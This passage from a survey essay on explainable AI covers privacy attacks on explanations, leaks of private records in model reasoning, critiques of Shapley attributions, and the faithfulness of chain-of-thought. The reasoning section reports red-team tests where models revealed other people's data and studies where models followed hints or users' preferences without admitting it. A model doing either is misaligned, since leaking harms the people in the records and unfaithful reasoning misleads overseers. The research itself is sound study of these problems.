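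Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanation is uniformly unsafe. The loan formula's gradient, for example, reveals the weights completely, but it is the same for every applicant, so it cannot be used to distinguish past borrowers from anyone else. Membership attacks based on counterfactuals also vary in success. With one method and a dataset on home-equity credit, Pawelczyk and colleagues could identify 5.13 per cent of the training records while misidentifying 1 per cent of other records as training records. Several other combinations of data and method gave results close to chance.

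### Defences and what they cost

Differential privacy offers the strongest general protection for training data. For any set of possible results, it requires that

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record) + δ

where ε and δ are numbers that the designer chooses, and smaller values protect people more. To achieve this, a common training method limits how much each record can affect each step of training and adds random noise. Anyone can then compute explanations from the finished model without weakening the guarantee, provided that they don't go back to the original records.

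The guarantee covers earlier borrowers but not the refused applicant, whose record was never in the training data. It would not stop a stranger from reconstructing her income from the letter, or stop anyone from copying the model.

It can also cost accuracy. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, compared it with cheaper changes to the explanations themselves, such as capping extreme attributions, deleting small ones, adding noise, or choosing safer settings. They measured the percentage of training records that an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only one in 1,000 others, so guessing would score 0.1. These are some of their results for photographs of ten kinds of object:

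| Method | What it shows | Original leakage | After DeepLeak | With differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Averaged gradients | 10.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple local model | 10.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| SHAP | Estimated Shapley values | 5.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ProtoDash | Representative examples | 14.90 | 0.00 | 13.84 |
| Anchors | Conditions that keep the output the same | 45.44 | 14.16 | 41.79 |

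Differentially private training made these models about 10 per cent less useful, while DeepLeak left them unchanged. The training also did little to reduce privacy leaks from ProtoDash, perhaps because ProtoDash selects examples from a dataset instead of relying only on the protected model.

The original leakage figures suggest that SmoothGrad and LIME are less safe than Shokri and colleagues thought, but Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack by comparing training records with images from a different source. When they used the same source for both, the attack scored only 0.07 for SmoothGrad and 0.37 for LIME. The stronger attack may work partly by recognising unfamiliar kinds of image, which would be less useful for telling one borrower from another.

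The privacy guarantee in this comparison was also weak. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so if an attacker wrongly accuses 0.1 per cent of outsiders, the guarantee caps the share of training records he can identify at 298 per cent, which is no limit. With ε = 1 and the same tiny δ, the cap would be about 0.27 per cent, but the model would probably lose more accuracy. The low figures in the last column therefore show how one attack performed and don't guarantee that other attacks would do as badly. DeepLeak has no formal guarantee either, as its designers acknowledge, and they chose its settings by testing them against their own attack.

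Ben Hmida and colleagues report that explanations lost at most about 3.3 per cent of their quality on average, and that many improved. They measured quality as stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But a stable explanation can be useless. If a bank sent every applicant the same attributions, they would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about anyone, but they would explain nothing. The researchers considered measuring faithfulness too, but found that the measure behaved inconsistently across methods, so it is unclear how much faithfulness the explanations lost.

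The drawback of coarser explanations is easier to see. If the bank rounds attributions to the nearest 5, the stranger can conclude only that the applicant's income is between 35 and 45. This protects her somewhat and still tells her what lowered her score. Rounding a counterfactual is harder. If the bank says "a debt of about 10", she might pay hers down to 11 and be refused again. If it says 8 to be safe, she will qualify but pay off 2,000 euros more than she needed to.

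### Private data in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People may read this text as an explanation, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaky Thoughts* that the reasoning of models acting as personal assistants often contained sensitive data about their users. Longer reasoning made the final answers more cautious but exposed more of this data in the reasoning itself.

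*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models keep other people's records confidential. In settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office, each model received three invented records and an instruction to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then asked for someone else's data, directly or indirectly. Depending on the model, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

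For one model, Qwen3 8B, reasoning reduced the share of answers with leaks from 55 to 42 per cent. But 65 per cent of its replies had leaks in either the answer or the reasoning, so showing users the reasoning exposed records in another 23 per cent of replies. This comparison is close to the one Oksuz and colleagues ask for, because the model and the request stay the same. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks.

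Even a refusal can reveal private information. When users asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, the larger Qwen3 32B refused for 75 per cent of people who had one. For people who did not, it refused in 25 per cent of cases and usually answered "no" in the rest. In its reasoning, the model checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) also found that reasoning slightly reduced leakage in the final response, from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent across four models that combined information from several tools. Reasoning did not make the whole output safe, however. In some other cases, a sensitive conclusion appeared only in the reasoning.

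An organisation could hide the reasoning, but users would lose anything they might have learned from it, and the text could still leak from stored logs. Not giving the model other people's records is safer. The only safeguard on Otroshi Shahreza's models was an instruction not to disclose the data, whereas a hospital could let its software retrieve only the logged-in patient's file.

### Whether the conflict is necessary

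*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) shows that explainability and privacy do not always conflict. It describes a Dutch auction with three bidders, in which the price falls until somebody bids. The paper calls a system explainable if a losing bidder always knows what she could have done differently to win, and private if she never knows whether a particular rival placed a bid at a given moment.

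| What the losing bidder sees | Explainable? | Private? |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own bids and the auctioneer's actions | No | Yes |
| Everyone's bids | Yes | No |
| Her own bids, the auctioneer's actions and a signal when the first bid arrives | Yes | Yes |

From the signal, she learns how early she had to bid but not who won. With only two bidders, though, the signal would identify her rival. The researchers can check such requirements automatically, but their prototype handles only systems with up to several thousand states. Their definition of privacy is also fairly weak, because it treats a bidder who is almost sure who bid as not knowing.

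The conflict therefore depends partly on the design and partly on what is being protected. An applicant who could answer Páez's what-if questions for every possible income and debt could reproduce the bank's rule. The bank therefore can't give applicants full understanding and also keep the rule secret, however carefully it words its explanations, and a court or regulator may have to weigh the two.

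Explaining a lending formula reveals the formula but need not reveal personal data, because an applicant can understand it perfectly without knowing who the earlier borrowers were. Shokri and colleagues similarly distinguish copying a model, which they regard as unavoidable when people can use it, from leaking its training data, which they regard as more likely a side effect of current methods. They are optimistic that explanations can protect privacy, though probably with some loss of quality.

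Some conflicts between explanation and privacy will remain when a decision depends on another person's data. If a patient does not get a kidney because someone else was sicker, the hospital cannot explain this without revealing something about the other patient. Saying that someone was sicker identifies nobody in a large transplant programme, but in a small one the patient may be able to guess who it was.

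An experiment could show how serious the conflict is for a particular system. The bank could repeat the test in which people look for mistakes in files, using volunteers and invented applicants, and hire attackers to reconstruct the applicants' incomes from the same explanations. Every attacker should have the same knowledge and number of queries. Suppose that with only the decision, volunteers found 20 per cent of the mistakes and attackers recovered 5 per cent of the incomes. Exact attributions might raise these figures to 50 and 100 per cent, and rounded ones to 48 and 8 per cent. Rounding would then protect most of the incomes while only slightly reducing the share of mistakes that volunteers found. If every explanation that helped volunteers helped attackers to a similar extent, the trade-off would be much harder to avoid.

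The bank would need a separate test for membership inference, using records that were and were not in its training data. It should report the results for unusual borrowers on their own, because an explanation could look safe on average while making many of the self-employed borrowers easy to identify.

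## Can explainability be defined mathematically?

Differential privacy defines one part of privacy as an inequality that researchers can prove without measuring how private people feel. Several researchers have tried to define explainability in a similar way. Some of their formulas include a rough model of the person receiving the explanation, while others measure only the system.

### Counting what a person has to hold in mind

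Islam and colleagues kept the most of the human. They started from a well-known estimate in psychology that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once, and called these pieces cognitive chunks. Their formula is:

E = w₁ ÷ Nᵢ + w₂ ÷ Nₒ + w₃ × (1 − I)

E is explainability, Nᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, and Nₒ is the number in the explanation. I measures how strongly the chunks interact, from 0 to 1. The three weights add up to 1 and are equal unless someone has a reason to change them.

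The bank's formula has two inputs, income and debt, which do not interact. An explanation that names both scores ⅙ + ⅙ + ⅓ = 0.67. An explanation that names only debt scores higher, ⅙ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.83, although the applicant learns less from it. An explanation that named only her star sign would also score 0.83, because the score does not depend on whether the explanation is true.

The chunks are also hard to count, because "debt-to-income ratio" may be one chunk for a loan officer and three for an applicant. Islam and colleagues accept that applying the formula to real recipients would require studies with people, but they used properties such as the depth of a decision tree instead.

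### Dividing up the score

Feature attributions leave out the recipient's memory and measure only how much each input contributed. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. In the loan example, the players are income and debt, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of whoever the bank compares her with.

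Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison person's values. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input k, in the form given in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), is:

φₖ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain k. In words, you switch the inputs from the comparison person's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that k makes. The loan example has only two orders, income first or debt first, so each share is the average of two changes. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and the table compares her with two people.

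| | Average applicant (income 50, debt 10) | Someone with her salary (income 40, debt 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison person's score | 25 − 10 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Score with only her income switched in | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Score with only her debt switched in | 25 − 15 = 10 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Her own score | 5 | 5 |
| Share of income | ½ × (−5 − 5) = −5 | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| Share of debt | ½ × (−5 − 5) = −5 | ½ × (−10 − 10) = −10 |

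The formula, the applicant and the total gap of −10 are the same in both columns, but income accounts for half of the refusal in the first column and none in the second.

Both columns are right. The first shows why the applicant scored less than a typical applicant, and the second shows why they scored less than someone with the same income. The comparison person is the foil that Miller found in human explanation, the unstated alternative in a why-question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) makes the same connection, citing cognitive psychology, and argues that the person who receives the explanation should consciously choose the comparison instead of leaving it as a technical setting. In practice, the software usually has a default, which the bank can change.

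The mathematics cannot make this choice. People often defend the Shapley value by pointing out that it is the only method that satisfies four axioms, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
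- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two smaller models, an input's share is the sum of its shares in each.

These axioms settle how to divide a gap once somebody has chosen one. They are silent on which gap to divide.

They also do not settle what it means to leave an input out. Suppose people who earn more also borrow more, so applicants with an income of 40 owe an average of 8, and those with a debt of 15 earn an average of 60. To leave out the applicant's debt, the bank could substitute the overall average of 10, as in the first column, or 8, the average for people with her income. If it uses the second approach for both inputs, her income alone gives 20 − 8 = 12 and her debt alone gives 30 − 15 = 15. Her shares become −6.5 for income and −3.5 for debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches give the same result only when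 the inputs are independent.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the Shapley value could be applied in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness proof had become meaningless. Some versions attribute part of a model's output to inputs the model never uses. For instance, if the bank recorded how many cars each applicant owned, the second approach could attribute the refusal partly to car ownership, because people with fewer cars tend to earn less.

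The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a model's probability, its log-odds or its final decision could change which input came out as most important. Compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 60, a debt of 12 and a score of 18. If the bank explains the score, income gets −10 and debt gets −3. If it explains the decision, the refusal is attributed entirely to income, because the other person would have been refused with her income (20 − 12 = 8) but not with her debt (30 − 15 = 15).

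Sarpong and Commey reviewed 105 works on attribution and concluded that every method makes assumptions of this kind. They want researchers to publish the assumptions along with the results, and offer a ten-item checklist. Publishing the assumptions would help other researchers more than applicants, few of whom could tell whether a stated assumption was reasonable.

### What an attribution cannot tell you

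Many people who receive an attribution want to know what to do next. An applicant who sees that income lowered her score might conclude that a small pay rise would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of attribution methods, this inference can be no better than a guess.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it handles models that add up separate functions of each input by giving each input the share it would have got if its function had been the whole model. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along the way from the comparison to the actual input.

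Two imaginary banks that look only at income show how the inference fails:

| Income | 38 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank's score | 19 | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| Second bank's score | 21 | 20 | 19 | 25 |

Suppose an applicant who earns 40 is compared with someone who earns 50. Income is the only input, so any complete method must attribute the entire gap, 20 − 25 = −5, to income at both banks. But raising her income to 42 would help her at the first bank and hurt her at the second.

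Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can always construct such pairs. Whatever the attribution, and whatever the model does near the applicant, some model combines the two. Suppose, then, that she uses the attribution to guess whether a small rise would raise or lower her score. Call her worst-case chance of being right when it would raise the score the specificity, and her worst-case chance of being right when it would lower the score the sensitivity. The theorem states that:

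specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two chances therefore add up to at most 1. She can match that by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always guessing that a rise would help (1 + 0).

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison cases must lie outside the range of changes she is considering. Second, the model must come from a class rich enough to include functions that bend as the second bank's does. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear formulas are not. An applicant who knew that the bank's rule was linear could work out the weight on income from her attribution, as described earlier, and use it to predict the effect of a rise in income.

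A worst-case result might not matter much if training rarely produced models like the second bank's, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

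Sarpong and Commey describe this theorem too broadly, as ruling out any attribution method that meets a few reasonable requirements. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The paper containing the theorem also proves that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. The theorem only rules out using a complete and linear attribution to answer a question that the attribution was not built for. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model to answer it. For example, the applicant could ask the bank to rescore her application with an income of 42.

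### Methods that disagree

Practitioners have noticed that attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

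Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in other ways. The simplest is the proportion of top-ranked inputs that two explanations share:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k

If two explanation methods each list five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Other measures also depend on whether the shared inputs have the same rank or sign. On four datasets, six popular methods often disagreed.

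In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong. The two columns of the loan table give different results for income because they answer different questions, so a data scientist who always picks a favourite method is also choosing which question to answer, probably without realising it.

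Huang and Marques-Silva make the more serious claim that Shapley values can be misleading even when computed exactly. They use the logic-based explanations described earlier, which are minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the output. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can have a Shapley value above zero, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that both can happen in the same case. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the input with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

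One can build a case of this kind from a simple lending rule. Suppose that a bank lends to anyone with a steady job, unless they have both an existing loan and a missed payment. Half of applicants have a job, half have missed a payment and nine in ten have a loan, all independently. An applicant with all three gets a refusal. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, her Shapley values are:

| Input | Relevant to the refusal? | Shapley value |
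|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Yes | −0.36 |
| Steady job | No | +0.14 |
| Existing loan | Yes | −0.06 |

The loan and the missed payment together guarantee the refusal, whether or not she has a job. Yet the job gets a larger value than the loan.

A defender of Shapley values could say that the plus sign makes this harmless, since it shows that the job counted in her favour. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects that reply, arguing that an irrelevant input plays no part in producing or changing the output. But the reply has some force in this example. The job does nothing to explain the refusal, yet if she cleared her loan, she would still need the job in order to be approved. Relevance and the Shapley value measure different things, so it is a mistake to read one as the other.

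Another possible defence is that the criticism applies to only one kind of Shapley value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it uses the definition from the best-known papers on the subject. That is a reasonable answer for people who use the standard software, but it doesn't settle whether a different version would avoid the problem.

### Scoring explanations automatically

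If explanation methods disagree, an obvious next step is to score them against the model and keep the best one. The usual scores don't involve people. The *deletion* test extends the erasure test described earlier by replacing the top-ranked inputs one after another and measuring how quickly the output falls. The *insertion* test starts from an empty input, adds the highest-ranked parts first and measures how quickly the output rises. A faithful explanation should produce a rapid change in both tests.

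A program cannot delete an applicant's income, so it has to replace it with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. If the program replaces each of her figures with zero, removing her income moves the score by 20 points and removing her debt moves it by 15, so an explanation that ranks income first does better. If it instead increases each figure by a random amount between 0 and 1, changing her income moves the score by 0.25 points on average and changing her debt moves it by 0.5, so an explanation that ranks debt first does better.

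In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. Replacing inputs with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the input's value, while adding random noise favours methods that use the weight alone. They also tested more than fifteen attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using pixel replacements such as black, blur, noise and average colours. The ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

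Insertion gave steadier rankings, but it did so by largely rewarding methods that quickly made the image look normal. The test begins with an image unlike anything in the model's training data, and 80 per cent of the score came from images that were still abnormal in this way. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements both removed the information and left a natural-looking image. They designed one that offers a better compromise, but it has to be calculated separately for each model.

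The scores also become less informative once researchers optimise for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. Such a method should score well on those curves, so a high score is no longer independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. The paper also applies other checks, such as whether scrambling the model's internal values changes the explanation, as it should.

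### Several accounts of the same network

Researchers might hope to avoid these choices by looking inside a network, since its calculations can be found there. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list and check a huge number of possible explanations.

One network with two hidden layers of three units each had learned a rule called XOR, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same rule. A network could compute it in more than one way, such as by checking that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. It could also check whether the first is up and the second down, or the reverse.

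The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and could interpret each one as a sequence of logical steps in 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They then started instead with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They used a causal test, the kind of swap described earlier for the network that imitates the bank. Both algorithms passed it perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

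Larger networks had more explanations, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ, but they think anyone who believes this should have to show why.

There is now some evidence from real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons that seemed to explain a model's answers and tested every subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the toy results may exaggerate the problem for a model's clearest decisions. The study also compared two ways of switching neurons off: setting them to zero and giving them values from another input. The two methods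 gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the choice of what to substitute matters inside the network too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) similarly found that circuit-based explanations changed with defensible analysis choices, and that the resulting circuits did not all do the same thing.

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The map can then perform the computation that researchers credit to the network.

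Most researchers prevent this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. The causal test cannot confirm that assumption, but it may be a good one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a trained large language model stores a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so.

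How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a mistake can use any explanation that lets her do so. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's network uses race has more reason to worry if one valid explanation includes a step that represents race and another does not.

### Reasoning written in words

The written reasoning of language models seems to avoid the problem of translation, because it is already in ordinary language. Researchers can measure how faithful this text is. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

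In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did this with two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its switches and the best in 89.9 per cent, and model size made little difference to this rate. In a cruder keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

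These percentages depend heavily on which judge is used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared different automatic judges on the same 10,276 cases. One combined a keyword search with a panel of three language models. The other was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that decided whether the answer depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
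|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3 per cent | 53.9 per cent |
| You chose this answer before | 68.6 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 60.4 per cent | 69.9 per cent |
| The grading software expects this answer | 80.6 per cent | 77.7 per cent |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 88.4 per cent | 79.4 per cent |
| All hints | 82.6 per cent | 69.7 per cent |

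A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the hint without admitting its influence. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but a stricter judge may not. The choice of method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the keyword search and seventh with the judge.

Hints in exam questions are also rather artificial. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied something closer to ordinary use, in which a model learns about a user's preferences and slants its answer to suit them. For example, it might discuss a vote on resettling refugees after finding out whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers varied whether this information came in the user's message or from a tool, such as a search of the user's emails, and whether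 it was stated outright or had to be inferred. They combined two rates:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records this in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without the reasoning recording it. On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool rather than a message, and also when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models to say where their information came from narrowed the gap between tools and messages on seven models and widened it on four.

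Even reasoning that mentions the real cause of an answer may have had no effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a small model's reasoning changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The model gave the hinted answer 37 per cent of the time without the hint and 95 per cent of the time with it. But in most of the hinted cases no step made an important difference, including the steps that mentioned the hint, because the hint had in effect settled the answer before the reasoning began. A test that checks only whether the reasoning mentions the hint would pass some of this reasoning as faithful.

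In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, so they don't have to judge the explanation's text. In one case, they gave the model Gemma-3-27B a short piece of code with inputs named "max" and "min", and it misdescribed the code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. An explanation that attributed the error to the names would have helped someone predict this drop.

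The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked an AI system to predict the results, with or without three tools that read a model's internal values. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool produces descriptions in plain English, but these included a causal claim in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where there was an effect to report. The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find behaviour that other researchers had planted in a model, so they may be better at revealing what a model represents than why it acts as it does.

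This test resembles Páez's what-if questions, with a program in place of the person. Somebody still has to decide which changes to ask about and how large an effect must be to count. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

### What someone still has to choose

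Researchers have formalised a good deal, then, but each formula takes at least one human decision as an input:

| What the mathematics settles | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|
| How to divide a gap between two scores | Whom to compare the applicant with, and what leaving out an input means |
| Whether an attribution can answer a question | Which question the recipient has |
| How far the output moves when inputs are deleted | What to put in their place |
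| Whether an account of a network passes a causal test | Which translations into human concepts to allow |
| How often written reasoning admits an influence | What counts as admitting it |

Some of these decisions concern the recipient, which supports Vilone and Longo's view that explainability is hard to formalise because it is tied to psychology. But psychology cannot be the only reason, because the XOR network has thousands of conflicting explanations and the deletion test gives conflicting results even when no person is involved. Part of the difficulty is that "why did the model do that?" is an incomplete question, even for a reader with perfect understanding.

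When a question doesn't specify what to explain or which comparison to make, people can agree on a rule that does. For example, a regulator could require every lender to explain the decision instead of the score, and to compare each refused applicant with the nearest approved applicant on the same income. Two banks' explanations would then be comparable, and neither bank could pick the comparison that suited it. But the rule wouldn't help an applicant who wanted to know why she had done worse than her better-paid neighbour, because her explanation, however precise, would compare her only with someone on her own income.

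## Can explainability be measured with people?

Finding out whether people understood an explanation means asking them or setting them a task. Even if a regulator made every bank compare refused applicants with the same kind of person, it still would not know whether the applicants understood what the banks told them. Psychologists have long-established rules for justifying such measures, and these apply to explainability too.

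### How psychologists justify a measure

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to defend a test when there is nothing certain to check it against. In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine further evidence. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student seems to other students and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety score higher than other groups. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result would be convincing, but few things except anxiety would produce them all.

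In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this approach to computing. They think people in the field often confuse a construct with the measure used in its place. For example, some US courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police sometimes arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

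*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the tests that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Four of them matter most here:

| Test | What it requires | What it would mean for the loan explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated measurements give similar results | Similar applicants get similar scores |
| Convergent validity | The measure agrees with other measures of the same construct | Applicants who say they understand can also answer questions |
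| Discriminant validity | The measure does not mainly follow a different construct | Scores do not rise just because applicants trust the bank |
| Predictive validity | The measure predicts relevant behaviour | Applicants with high scores find more mistakes in their files |

Explainability fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because Cronbach and Meehl's constructs are attributes of people and explainability is supposed to be an attribute of a system. Researchers can measure an applicant's understanding, but they have to infer the system's explainability from it, much as a school might judge a textbook by its pupils' exam results. Good pupils would do well with any book, so the school needs to compare them with similar pupils who used a different one.

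This also changes what reliability means, because researchers should expect agreement only among recipients of the same kind. If two people get different lengths for the same table, at least one of them has made a mistake. But if an engineer understands an explanation and an applicant does not, both results may be correct.

Measurement cannot settle some disagreements. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who dispute formulas for fairness are often really disputing what fairness is. Explainability seems similar, because someone who regards it as a property of the model will not accept applicants' answers as a measure of it, however well researchers design the questions.

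### Questionnaires that mix the constructs

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed an Explanation Satisfaction Scale for research like DARPA's. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand a system. Users rate eight statements about the explanation from 1 to 5. The table shows two of these statements, along with statements from two older trust questionnaires that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed.

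| Questionnaire | What it is meant to measure | Sample statement | What else may affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2018 | Satisfaction with an explanation | The explanation "seems complete" | Transparency |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2018 | Satisfaction with an explanation | It "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software | Trust |
| Jian and colleagues, 2000 | Trust in automation | "I am familiar with the system" | Experience |
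| Madsen and Gregor, 2000 | Trust in a decision aid | "It is easy to follow what the system does" | Understanding |

A mixed score can be lower for a good explanation than for a vague one. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it penalised her for applying after midnight. On a scale from 1 to 5, she might give 5 for understanding, 5 for openness and 1 for trust, an average of 3.7. A vague, friendly letter might get 3, 4 and 5, an average of 4. The vague letter would score higher because it left out the rule that would have made her trust the bank less.

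The evidence for the satisfaction scale is thin. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" ratings along with "essential" ones, which made agreement easier to reach. Even so, average agreement was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among those with doctorates, below the recommended minimum of 0.50.

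Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The maximum score on the eight published statements is 40 (8 × 5), below the 42.75 average, so the volunteers may have used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues called this a test of discriminant validity and concluded that the scale was valid. But the test did not show that the scale separates satisfaction from trust or a sense of openness, which is what discriminant validity usually means.

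The same team's later version of the scale, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), drops the statement about when to trust the software but keeps one about whether the explanation shows how accurate the software is.

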